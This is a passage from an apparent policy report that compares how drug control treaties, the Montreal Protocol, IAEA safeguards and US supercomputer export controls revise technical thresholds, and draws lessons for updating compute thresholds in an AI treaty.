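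|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and its resin from Schedule IV | 27–25–1 | Adopted |
| Add dronabinol, a form of cannabis's main active ingredient (THC), to Schedule I | 23–28–2 | Rejected |
| Remove cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24–27–2 | Rejected |
| Exempt preparations of mainly cannabidiol with at most 0.2% THC | 6–43–4 | Rejected |

The remaining four proposals depended on the dronabinol proposal, so they failed too. Cannabis was removed from Schedule IV, where it had been listed with heroin for 59 years, but it stayed in Schedule I and so remained under full international control. If one supporter had voted against the change, it would have failed on a tie. It would also have failed under the 1971 convention, which requires 36 votes.

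Critics can reasonably cite these votes as a case of politics overriding science. TNI's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy* reports that Russia had organised a group of countries, including 15 with votes, against any change to the scheduling of cannabis. But the United States and Canada supported the change to Schedule IV and opposed the one on dronabinol. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as China and Russia, did not support the 0.2% limit, the only numerical threshold in the package. More than 600 experts from over 100 countries had attended meetings on the proposals that summer, so the governments at least had access to technical advice.

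The delay is harder to defend. The conventions set no deadline for voting on a recommendation, so governments can postpone a decision indefinitely. An AI treaty could avoid this by using tacit acceptance, where a change takes effect unless enough governments object by a set date.

### Coca: a decision without a vote

The coca leaf review has attracted the opposite complaint. Coca leaf is in Schedule I of the 1961 convention, alongside cocaine, although it typically contains less than 1% cocaine. *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) compares the effect of chewing the leaf or drinking coca tea to that of coffee. Indigenous peoples in the Andes have used the plant for thousands of years. Bolivia asked for a review in June 2023, and Colombia later backed the request. Supporters hoped the review would end the leaf's treatment as a narcotic.

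On 2 December 2025 the expert committee recommended keeping coca leaf in Schedule I. According to WHO (2026), it accepted that traditional chewing and tea did not appear to pose significant public health risks. But it considered coca leaf easy and profitable to convert into cocaine, and worried about the fast-growing cocaine market. In March 2026 the Commission did not vote on coca leaf because WHO had not proposed a change.

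WOLA, a human rights group that works on Latin America, objected that a small group of technical experts with no special expertise in coca, Indigenous knowledge or human rights had settled the matter. It also argued that the committee's reasons had nothing to do with the evidence in the committee's own review. This second objection goes too far on one point, because convertibility into a listed drug is a test in the treaty itself. But the fear that removing coca would weaken control of cocaine is a judgement about policing and markets, which elected governments have at least as good a claim to make as pharmacologists.

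The 1961 convention made the experts' view nearly impossible to challenge. The Commission may change the schedules only "in accordance with the recommendation" of WHO, and parties may appeal only against decisions that amend them. Bolivia and Colombia therefore had no proposal on coca to vote for and no decision to appeal against, though Singapore reaffirmed the Commission's authority over scheduling at the same session, according to CND Blog's *Plenary* (2026).

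A technical body for AI would have even more influence if its advice to change nothing never went to governments. The review left coca leaf under the same control as before, but an unchanged compute threshold would grow weaker every year. An AI treaty could let a minority of parties, perhaps a fifth, force a vote whenever the body recommended keeping the threshold unchanged.

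## The Montreal Protocol: assessment panels and binding adjustments

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets governments tighten controls without an expert recommendation. Its 198 parties meet every year, and any of them can propose a faster phase-out of a listed chemical. If the parties adopt the change, called an adjustment, it becomes binding some months later without ratification. Three expert panels supply evidence but do not set the controls. By contrast, Bolivia and Colombia got no vote on coca in 2026 because WHO's experts had recommended no change. Adding a new chemical to the Protocol still takes an amendment, and the most recent one took seven years to negotiate.

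### Adjustments and amendments

The Protocol limits how much of each group of chemicals a country may produce and consume. Article 2(9), in the current text on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* page, lets the parties adjust the size and timing of the required cuts. It also lets them adjust the weights used to compare a tonne of one chemical with a tonne of another, both for ozone depletion (ozone-depleting potentials) and for global warming. An AI treaty could likewise use one procedure to update both its compute threshold and its rules for counting compute.

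The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must seek consensus and may vote only as a last resort. An adjustment then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the voting developing countries and a majority of the other voting parties. Developing countries here are those that qualify under Article 5, which gives countries with low consumption per person later deadlines.

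Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. A proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed countries. The developing countries could not impose a change by themselves, and 20 developed countries could block one. An AI treaty could adapt this double majority by separating the states that are home to leading AI developers from the others. But if only two states were home to leading developers, each would have a veto. If there were three, any two could block a change.

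After the parties adopt an adjustment, the UN Secretary-General notifies them, and the adjustment takes effect six months after that notification unless they have chosen another date. Under Article 2, it is "binding on all Parties", and no party can opt out.

Adding new substances requires an amendment, which is slower than an adjustment. Under the 1985 ozone convention's amendment rule, set out on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9* page, two-thirds of the Protocol's parties present and voting can adopt an amendment. By default, it enters into force after two-thirds of all the parties have ratified it, but each of the Protocol's amendments has set a lower threshold of 20 ratifications. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In 1990 the parties recommended reviewing the rule to speed up amendments to protocols, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*, but the current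 text still requires ratification.

Amendments spread unevenly as a result. By September 2007, 186 of the 191 parties had ratified the 1990 amendment, but only 132 had ratified the one from 1999, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). These gaps also limit which parties an adjustment can bind. Thirteen parties had not ratified the 1992 amendment that first controlled hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a family of coolants, so they would presumably not have to follow a faster HCFC schedule. If an AI treaty added a new kind of threshold by amendment, later adjustments to that threshold would have the same gaps.

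### The three panels

Article 6 requires the parties to assess the protocol's controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene expert panels and decide who sits on them and what they should study. The panels report through the secretariat within a year of being convened.

The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* describes the three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel, which draws on hundreds of scientists, studies the ozone layer and the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how ozone loss affects health and the environment, and its members work mainly on how light affects living things and chemicals. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP, examines whether substitutes work, what they cost and how much of each chemical countries still use.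 The panels' next full assessments are due by 31 December 2026, for the parties to consider in 2027.

TEAP is the closest of the three to the standing technical body that an AI treaty might need. It has about 18 to 22 members and five committees of about 20 people each, which specialise in areas such as refrigeration and fire suppression. Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the annual meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs of each committee appoint its other members in consultation with TEAP. About half the experts are supposed to come from developing countries. Besides the four-yearly assessment, TEAP publishes annual progress reports and answers specific requests from the parties, so a government that doubts a limit does not have to wait for the next full review.

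Under its terms of reference, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", but it may give technical recommendations when the parties ask for them. The line between technical and policy advice is not always clear. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, TEAP co-chair Stephen Andersen told governments at the 2007 meeting that the panel recommended a faster phase-out of HCFCs, though the current terms date only from 2012. A panel report has no legal effect. A government has to turn the findings into a proposal, and the parties have to adopt it.

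### Experts with employers

The people who know whether a new coolant works are often those who make it or build equipment for it. This exposes TEAP to the criticism that industry helps to assess its own regulation. An expert has a reason to call alternatives unready if their employer sells the old chemical, or to recommend a replacement too soon if their employer sells it. In December 2005, governments postponed a Canadian proposal for guidelines on disclosing such interests. The terms they adopted for TEAP in 2012 include a code of conduct and guidelines on disclosure and conflicts of interest.

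The main reply to the criticism is that a panel without industry experts would know much less about what factories can do. The code is meant to strengthen public confidence "while encouraging experienced and competent persons" to serve. Members act in a personal capacity, cannot take instructions from governments or companies, and cannot be current representatives of a party. Reports need consensus but must reflect minority views. TEAP can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, and the member can appeal to the parties.

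Even with these rules, outsiders can see little of how members behave, because TEAP allows no observers and restricts access to its drafts. The experts are also volunteers, which favours people whose employers can spare them. In 2007 Switzerland proposed paying for travel and meetings for TEAP's committee on methyl bromide, a pesticide that depletes ozone. The United States opposed the proposal, and it was dropped. An AI treaty that wanted independent experts would probably have to pay them.

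Governments have also approved both more and less than the experts advised. Countries can request exemptions for "critical" uses of methyl bromide, and TEAP's committee recommends amounts. In 2006, every party that challenged those recommendations got more than the committee had advised for some uses. A year later, the parties granted the large users and producers less than the committee had recommended. Because the parties make the final decision, biased advice would matter but would not automatically become law.

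### The 2007 adjustment

HCFCs were introduced to replace chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they do less damage to the ozone layer. Under the schedule in force in early 2007, developed countries had to stop consuming HCFCs by 2030 and developing countries by 2040. In 2001 the European Community had suggested that TEAP study an earlier end date, but governments considered that premature, according to *HCFC Phase Out* (2007), a briefing by the environmental campaign group EIA.

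The 2006 scientific assessment set out options for speeding up the ozone layer's recovery. In a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties noted with concern that chlorine in the atmosphere would return to its pre-1980 level 10 to 15 years later than scientists had thought. They also asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to study the benefits of ending HCFC use sooner. The panel's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* came out in August 2007, a month before the annual meeting.

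The meeting had six proposals before it, four from individual countries (Micronesia, Mauritania, Mauritius and the United States) and one each from two groups of countries. The six-month rule required proposals to be in circulation by 17 March, five months before the report appeared.

When the parties met in Montreal, one of the task force's leaders told them that the task force had not examined the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives. Kuwait called a faster phase-out unrealistic. China, the largest producer of HCFCs, cited a lack of technology and economic harm. A small group then negotiated in private from Tuesday to Friday, mostly about money, the size of the cuts and the baseline for measuring them. The United States suggested a baseline of 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted a later one. The compromise gave developing countries a baseline of 2009–2010 in return for larger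 cuts.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* set the final schedule, which moved the HCFC phase-out dates for developed and developing countries ten years earlier. Developed countries had to cut HCFCs by 75% by 2010, by 90% by 2015 and almost completely by 2020. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 and then make cumulative cuts of 10%, 35% and 67.5% before the phase-out in 2030. Both groups could keep a small amount for another decade to service existing equipment. Governments bargained over the figures in the schedule, which the panels' work had informed.

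The parties adopted the adjustment on 21 September 2007. *Protocol van Montreal betreffende stoffen die de ozonlaag afbreken* (2008), published in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty gazette, records that the UN notified governments on 14 November and that the change took effect on 14 May 2008. That was 236 days after adoption and at least 424 days after the proposals had to be in circulation.

This adjustment took 424 days from proposal to legal effect, which was fairly quick compared with 600 days for the Novichok listing but would still be slow for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a threshold that was right when a government proposed it would be about 3.6 times too high by the time it took effect. If the compute fell sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high. Faster negotiations would not remove the six months' notice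 before the meeting or the six-month wait after notification, so an AI treaty that copied Article 2(9) would need to shorten both periods.

The ozone treaty works despite these waits partly because its limits tighten automatically. If the 2007 talks had failed, the older schedule would have stayed in force, and it still led to a phase-out. A fixed compute threshold does not tighten over time. An AI treaty could combine a falling threshold with an adjustment procedure, so that if the parties deadlocked, the threshold would keep falling, even if on a poorly timed schedule.

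### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Because HFCs were not on the treaty's lists, the parties could not control them by adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, describes seven years of negotiation that ended after an all-night session in Rwanda in October 2016. The parties agreed to cut HFCs by 80% or 85%, with different timetables for four groups of countries.

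| | 2007 adjustment | Kigali Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Faster phase-out of HCFCs | First controls on HFCs |
| Adoption | 21 September 2007 | 15 October 2016 |
| Entry into force | 14 May 2008 | 1 January 2019 |
| Days from adoption to entry into force | 236 | 808 |
| Ratification | None | Each state separately; 173 of 198 by July 2026 |

Like the earlier amendments, the Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications to enter into force, and it reached that number more than a year before its start date. This low threshold let willing states begin early, but the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The US president did not send it to the Senate until 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022). To encourage states to join, the amendment will ban trade in HFCs between parties and non-parties from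 2033.

HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year in 2016. At 15%, it would grow by about 36% in 808 days. If the required compute fell threefold each year, a compute threshold would be about 11 times too high after the same period. Delays that did relatively little harm to the ozone treaty could therefore make an AI treaty's definition useless.

The parties can now change the HFC schedule by adjustment because the Kigali Amendment added HFCs to the treaty's lists. Before that, they needed a new amendment each time industry moved to a CFC substitute that the treaty did not cover, first HCFCs and then HFCs. If an AI treaty let the parties adjust only its training threshold, they would similarly need an amendment to cover developers who turned to run-time compute or distillation. Drafters could avoid some of the delay of amending the treaty by listing several measures at the start, even if some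 have no limit yet.

### Substitutes and money

The HCFC deal was easier to reach because most users wanted cold food, insulating foam or cool buildings, and cared little which chemical provided them. By 2007 the European Community could argue that alternatives existed for most uses. The schedule gave factories years to change, and servicing allowances protected people who had already bought equipment. Slower phase-outs in developing countries spread the cost further.

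Funding then helped the parties agree on the faster schedule. The Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, pays developing countries' extra costs of complying with the treaty. By 2007, pledges to it exceeded $2 billion. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the faster schedule and funding. In the decision, the parties promised support that was "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs". China had led the opposition to a faster phase-out, but accepted it after obtaining commitments on funding and access to alternatives. Russia, which could not draw on the fund, said the schedule would be difficult but did not try to stop it. The United States was especially keen on a faster phase-out because HCFCs also warm the climate.

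These conditions would hold only partly for AI. A hospital that wants help reading scans may be satisfied with a small specialised model instead of a very large general one. But a company or government that wants the most capable system in the world has no substitute, because the ability it wants is often the one the treaty restricts. Safer training methods could eventually become a substitute if they let developers build equally useful systems with less risk, but governments could not assume that such methods would arrive on schedule.

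A fund could still help countries without large AI industries. It might pay for inspectors, or give researchers access to approved models if their countries accept a lower threshold. It would do less to persuade the countries whose consent matters most. The extra cost of a different coolant is fairly easy to calculate and repay, but the loss from giving up a possible military or commercial lead is not. An adjustment procedure copied from the Protocol would therefore face more opposition than the original did over HCFCs, even with the same voting rule.

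### When a later decision is not law

The parties also take many decisions that are neither adjustments nor amendments. A dispute over the pesticide methyl bromide showed that these decisions can have little legal force in the United States. A 1997 adjustment required developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for amounts that the parties "decide to permit" for critical uses. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and met again in a special session in March 2004.

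The parties could return to the question quickly partly because the default was a ban. Without a decision, farmers would have had no exemption, so governments that wanted one had a strong reason to keep negotiating. An AI treaty could create the same pressure by banning training runs above a threshold unless the parties approved them.

In March 2004 the parties agreed that the United States had critical uses for 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide. They allowed 7,659 tonnes of new production, with existing stocks to supply the rest. They said that countries should take available stocks into account and keep critical uses to a minimum. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had ignored those conditions and that the country's stockpile should have reduced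 new production.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected the claim in August 2006. It held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, the US statute that implements the Protocol. The court treated the exemption clause as an "agreement to agree" that left its conditions to later meetings. In its view, the decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting its words, and were political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation. By analogy, if treaty partners promised to save fuel and their diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, that limit would not become US law.

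The court also warned that a contrary ruling would raise constitutional problems, because Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty changes without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. A law journal note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2017), classes these remarks as dicta, comments the court did not need to decide the case. In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that the holding was "precise and limited" and left open whether US courts must follow the judgments of international tribunals.

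Adjustments have a firmer basis in US law than the methyl bromide decisions. The Protocol makes adjustments binding, and the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The court did not rule on whether adjustments are enforceable, because the NRDC and the EPA agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. The court's concern about changing a treaty without the Senate's consent could in principle apply to adjustments too, but Congress's express reference to them makes such a challenge harder.

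Congress can also withhold this automatic effect. In 1998 it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's methyl bromide schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and not to go further. For HFCs, it wrote a separate schedule into a 2020 statute, so a future adjustment could differ from domestic law, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The adjustment would not change the domestic schedule by itself, but the EPA could speed up that schedule after receiving a suitable petition, or Congress could pass a new law.

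An AI treaty could have the same problem if it let later "decisions" set its threshold without stating their legal effect. It would be safer for the treaty to name the procedure for changing the threshold and state that the results are binding, and for each country's implementing law to refer to the threshold as adjusted from time to time. Without that reference, a new threshold could bind a government internationally while its courts still applied the old one to developers.

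## The IAEA: a governing board that can revise technical annexes

All the Montreal Protocol's parties can take part in adopting a binding adjustment. For nuclear inspections, governments in 1997 gave a similar power to a much smaller body, the 35-state Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Board can revise two lists of nuclear activities and equipment that states must report. A revision would take effect four months after the Board adopted it, without ratification. The Board has never revised the lists, which still describe the nuclear industry of the mid-1990s.

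### Organs and layers of rules

The IAEA has three main organs. Every member state has a vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Board of Governors takes most decisions about inspections, and the secretariat, under a Director General, employs the inspectors and technical experts. The General Conference elects some of the Board's members, and the outgoing Board designates others from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The Conference elected 11 members in September 1999, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *IAEA General Conference* (1999).

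No state has a veto on the Board. The agency's founding treaty, its Statute, requires only a majority of those present and voting for most decisions (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), so 18 votes are enough when all 35 members vote. Changing the Statute itself is much slower. The General Conference approved an amendment on the Board's membership in 1999, but two-thirds of all member states must accept it, and the number required rises as more states join. In a leaflet of September 2024, the IAEA was still asking governments to accept the amendment.

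The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards, but leaves the details to an agreement between each state and the agency. The IAEA says a state must start negotiating by the day it deposits its ratification of the NPT and finish within 18 months. The agreements follow a model that the Board approved in 1971. Further documents, called subsidiary arrangements, set out the procedures for particular plants. The agency can therefore change much of what its inspectors do without an amendment to the NPT, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block.

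The model agreement also goes out of date slowly. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) points out that the agreement describes duties in functional terms, which apply to any type of reactor or fuel plant. More specific rules need updating, but only some of those updates require fresh consent.

| Rule | Who can change it | Must each state accept the change? |
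|---|---|---|
| Which materials count as "special fissionable material" | The Board | Yes |
| When a state must report plans for a new plant | The Board, then an exchange of letters with each state | Yes |
| The "significant quantities" used to plan inspections | The IAEA | Not for the figures themselves |
| Activities and equipment to report under the Additional Protocol | The Board, on experts' advice | No, once the state has joined the protocol |

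### Neptunium and the definition of weapons material

Article XX of the Statute defines special fissionable material as plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and "such other fissionable material" as the Board may determine. A majority of the Board could therefore add an element to the definition. Under the model safeguards agreement, however, a later addition applies to a state's agreement "only upon acceptance by the State", according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

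In 1999 the Board had to decide what to do about neptunium and americium, two elements that form in nuclear fuel and could be used in a bomb. In WISE International's *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste*, the analyst David Albright had warned that a state without nuclear weapons could accumulate significant amounts of both without IAEA verification. According to the article, adding them to the definition would probably take time.

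The Board added neither neptunium nor americium. It judged the risk from neptunium to be considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and chose to monitor it through voluntary exchanges of letters. The agency wrote to 39 states asking for information on their stocks, exports and separation of neptunium, with annual updates. Inspectors can also check that plants able to separate neptunium are operating as declared. The Board saw practically no risk from americium at the time, so it told the Director General to monitor supplies and report back when appropriate.

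This was a sensible response to a small risk. It produced some information without first requiring dozens of governments to accept a new legal category. An AI agency could similarly ask for voluntary reports on a new way of avoiding a compute threshold, such as distillation, while governments decide whether to regulate it. But a government with something to hide could decline to answer.

### Significant quantities

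The IAEA also plans its inspections with numbers that are not in the NPT. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. A state that diverted less would still break its agreement.

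Moore (2025) writes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which makes any change politically charged. The uranium values have stayed the same since at least 1980.

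Governments do not need to ratify a new significant quantity, but they would have to pay for any extra inspections it required. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem each time it lowered a compute threshold and brought more developers under inspection. With a fixed budget, it would have a reason to leave the threshold too high. Drafters could link the budget to the number of covered developers, or let the agency inspect the smaller ones less often.

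### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

In 1991, soon after the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had an extensive secret programme to produce nuclear weapons. In routine inspections, however, the agency could visit only specified points in declared plants. Its head of safeguards, Pierre Goldschmidt, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that this limited its ability to detect hidden activity that used no declared material. The definition of nuclear material was not at fault, since safeguards agreements like Iraq's already cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not.

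In 1992 the Board quickly approved a change to when states should send design information about a new plant. States had been sending it 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the plant. Under the new rule, they were to send it as soon as they decided to build. Each state then accepted the rule by exchanging letters with the agency.

According to an IAEA report to the General Conference, the secretariat presented a wider plan, Programme 93+2, in December 1993. It led to "Part 1" measures, which the agency could carry out under its existing legal authority, and "Part 2" measures, which needed new authority from states.

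Environmental sampling, a search for traces of nuclear activity, illustrates the division between Part 1 and Part 2. Under Part 1, inspectors could take samples at places they already had a right to enter. Sampling elsewhere used the same science but required the wider access in Part 2, because letting inspectors into more places was a new obligation.

The Part 2 measures took much longer. In June 1996 the Board set up a committee to draft them, and 61 states attended its first meetings the next month, the IAEA reported. On 15 May 1997, about six years after the discovery in Iraq, the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors information about a state's whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site.

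The model protocol binds a state only once that state concludes its own protocol with the agency. By mid-December 1999 the Board had approved 46 protocols, but only eight had entered into force. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023) report in *Panel Discussion* that by 2023 about a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements still had no protocol in force, including a couple with substantial nuclear industries. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a time (IAEA 2025), but did not ratify it.

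Even a modest correction can take decades if each state has to agree to it. In 2005 the Board decided to tighten a separate protocol that spared states with very little nuclear material most inspection procedures, having recognised it as a weakness in the system. Twenty years later, states were still replacing the old version one at a time. The IAEA reports that five states amended their protocols and Saudi Arabia gave up its own between July 2024 and June 2025.

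An AI treaty could divide its rules in a similar way. The inspectorate could adopt a better method of estimating training compute from records it already had a right to see, as long as the new method did not change which models were covered. A right to enter more data centres or read companies' source code would need fresh consent. A lower compute threshold is harder to classify, because it changes only a number but puts duties on more developers. The Additional Protocol's lists are a useful precedent for this case, because governments agreed in advance that the Board could extend reporting duties by amending the lists.

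### Two lists that nobody has revised

Annex I of the protocol lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge parts and building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material). States report each year on the scale of these activities. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose export they must report every quarter. Analysts compare exporters' reports with importers' to find purchases that do not fit a country's declared programme.

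The negotiators expected both lists to become outdated. In 1996 they disagreed about whether the Board should be able to revise them alone or should need the approval of the General Conference or of every state in the protocol. Belgium proposed the compromise that became Article 16. The Board decides, but only on the advice of an "open-ended working group of experts", to which any IAEA member can send someone. A member without a protocol can therefore help shape duties that will not apply to it. The negotiators rejected a proposal to let the secretariat choose the experts.

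Goodman and Stern expect such a group to work by consensus unless its members decide otherwise. Its report would have no legal effect until the Board acted, but the Board's decision would then change every existing protocol at once. This avoids the mix of different obligations that ordinary amendments create.

The negotiators also used the promise of easy revision to settle a dispute over whether Annex I should cover the production of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting only the items everyone accepted and adding others later by amendment. Goodman and Stern report that nobody formally proposed an amendment to either list in the 26 years that followed. The web page for the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* lists no changes except corrections from 1998.

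The one serious attempt to revise the annexes ended before it reached the expert group. In 2006 the secretariat suggested a review to a committee that the Board had set up to strengthen safeguards, but the committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew (2023), in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, blames this partly on the committee being political from the outset.

Meanwhile, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, kept revising the list from which the negotiators had taken Annex II. This "trigger list" names equipment that members should export only if the buyer accepts safeguards. By 2019 it had reached its fourteenth revision. Sevini and colleagues give the main additions since 1997, none of which is in Annex II.

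| Year | Additions to the suppliers' list |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Reactor internals; heat exchangers; neutron detectors; heavy water upgrade systems |
| 2000 | Systems for converting uranium dioxide to uranium tetrachloride |
| 2007 | Special valves for enrichment plants |
| 2013 | External thermal shields; neutron measurement systems; solidification or liquefaction stations; ammonia converters |

The suppliers had an easier task because their guidelines are not a treaty and exporters share an interest in stopping competitors from selling what they themselves refuse to sell. The IAEA's lists apply to many countries outside the group, and some of these may see an update as an attempt to extend the suppliers' rules to them.

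The IAEA could have made Annex II follow the suppliers' list automatically. When it set up a voluntary scheme for reporting exports in 1993, the secretariat proposed using the suppliers' list "as amended from time to time". The Board accepted the list but insisted on approving each later change for the scheme. It approved changes only twice, in 1994 and 1996. An automatic link in the Additional Protocol would have added all ten items in the table to Annex II. It would also have let a group of exporters create new duties for states that had no vote in it.

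Delay has made the power harder to use. Goodman and Stern write that governments now see the "simplified" procedure as a significant hurdle. According to Sevini and colleagues, the secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to act first, and some governments may fear having to change their domestic laws. Mayhew argues that regular reviews would keep the first use of Article 16 from becoming a political event.

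Mayhew led a study that considered 38 technologies and presented 12 as examples of gaps in the annexes. One is the electrorefiner, which is used in some newer methods of reprocessing nuclear fuel. The entry on reactor pumps refers to a US engineering standard that has since changed, so exporters may report too much or too little. Mayhew also suggests that experts might remove nuclear-grade graphite from the annexes because it has become much easier to obtain.

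These specialists all favour a review and make a good case that the lists are outdated, but it is less clear how much harm this does. None of them cites a weapons programme that escaped notice because of a missing entry, and safeguards still cover the nuclear material itself. Inspectors lose some useful clues when an annex is outdated, much as they do with an outdated schedule under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

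### Compute has no critical mass

Many proposals for an international AI agency use the IAEA as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many uses, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The IAEA's process for updating its rules is a good example of a useful comparison.

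A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It depends on physical properties such as the isotope, density and shape, which do not change from year to year. Significant quantities also involve judgements about processing losses and a bomb-maker's skill, but the US and IAEA figures for plutonium differ only by a factor of two. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell threefold a year, a fixed compute threshold would be off by a factor of two in under eight months. At sixfold a year, it would take less than five.

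The four-month wait in Article 16 would be tolerable for an AI treaty. A threshold that was right when a board adopted it would be about 1.4 times too high when it took effect if the required compute fell threefold a year, and 1.8 times too high if it fell sixfold. But the IAEA's procedure starts only when someone makes a proposal, and nobody has made one since 1997. Similar inaction would harm a compute threshold far more than the wait.

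An AI treaty could still borrow the IAEA's layers, with general duties in the treaty and thresholds in an annex that a board can revise by majority vote. It would also need a timetable. For example, the expert group could report every six months, and the board could be required to vote on a specific number within weeks. If the board missed the deadline, the treaty would need a default, such as automatically adopting the experts' number. The IAEA has managed without such a default because plutonium remains under safeguards whether or not the Board updates its lists. If an AI board failed to act, more and more dangerous models would fall below the threshold and outside the treaty.

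## Export controls on supercomputers: an earlier computing threshold

Unlike the IAEA's Board, US presidents readily used their power to revise a technical limit. Companies needed an export licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, and presidents changed this threshold seven times between 1993 and January 2002. It rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency. Officials could change the threshold within months, but they took more than ten years to replace the measure of speed it used, which a government-commissioned study had already judged poor in 1995.

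### Measuring speed in MTOPS

The controls measured computers' speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated it with a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance. The result was a theoretical speed, which could differ from the computer's speed on a particular job. MTOPS is a rate, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A computer running at 190,000 MTOPS, the highest level the United States set in this unit, would need more than a million years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

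The table shows the level for civilian buyers in countries the United States considered a proliferation risk, including China, Russia and India. The levels before 1996 applied to exports more generally. The figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and the last column compares each level with the top of that range.

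| Date of change | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Multiple of a 12,000-MTOPS desktop |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 0.02 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 0.13 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 0.6 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 1.0 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 1.7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 7 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | 16 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | – |

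An ordinary office computer of 2004 would have counted as a supercomputer under the levels of 1992 and 1994, and many desktops of 2004 would have needed a licence under the 1996 level. The level roughly doubled each year on average, but it stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold in five steps. From 1996 to 2000, military buyers faced a separate, lower level, which began at 2,000 MTOPS.

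### Coordination through CoCom and Wassenaar

The United States could not keep fast computers from the Soviet Union and its satellites if American allies sold them. From 1949 Western governments coordinated their controls on sensitive technology through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee. Members worked from a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's exports. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict.

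The United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, also had their own agreement from 1984, which covered sales to non-communist countries. In 1993 the United States raised the agreement's threshold to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500.

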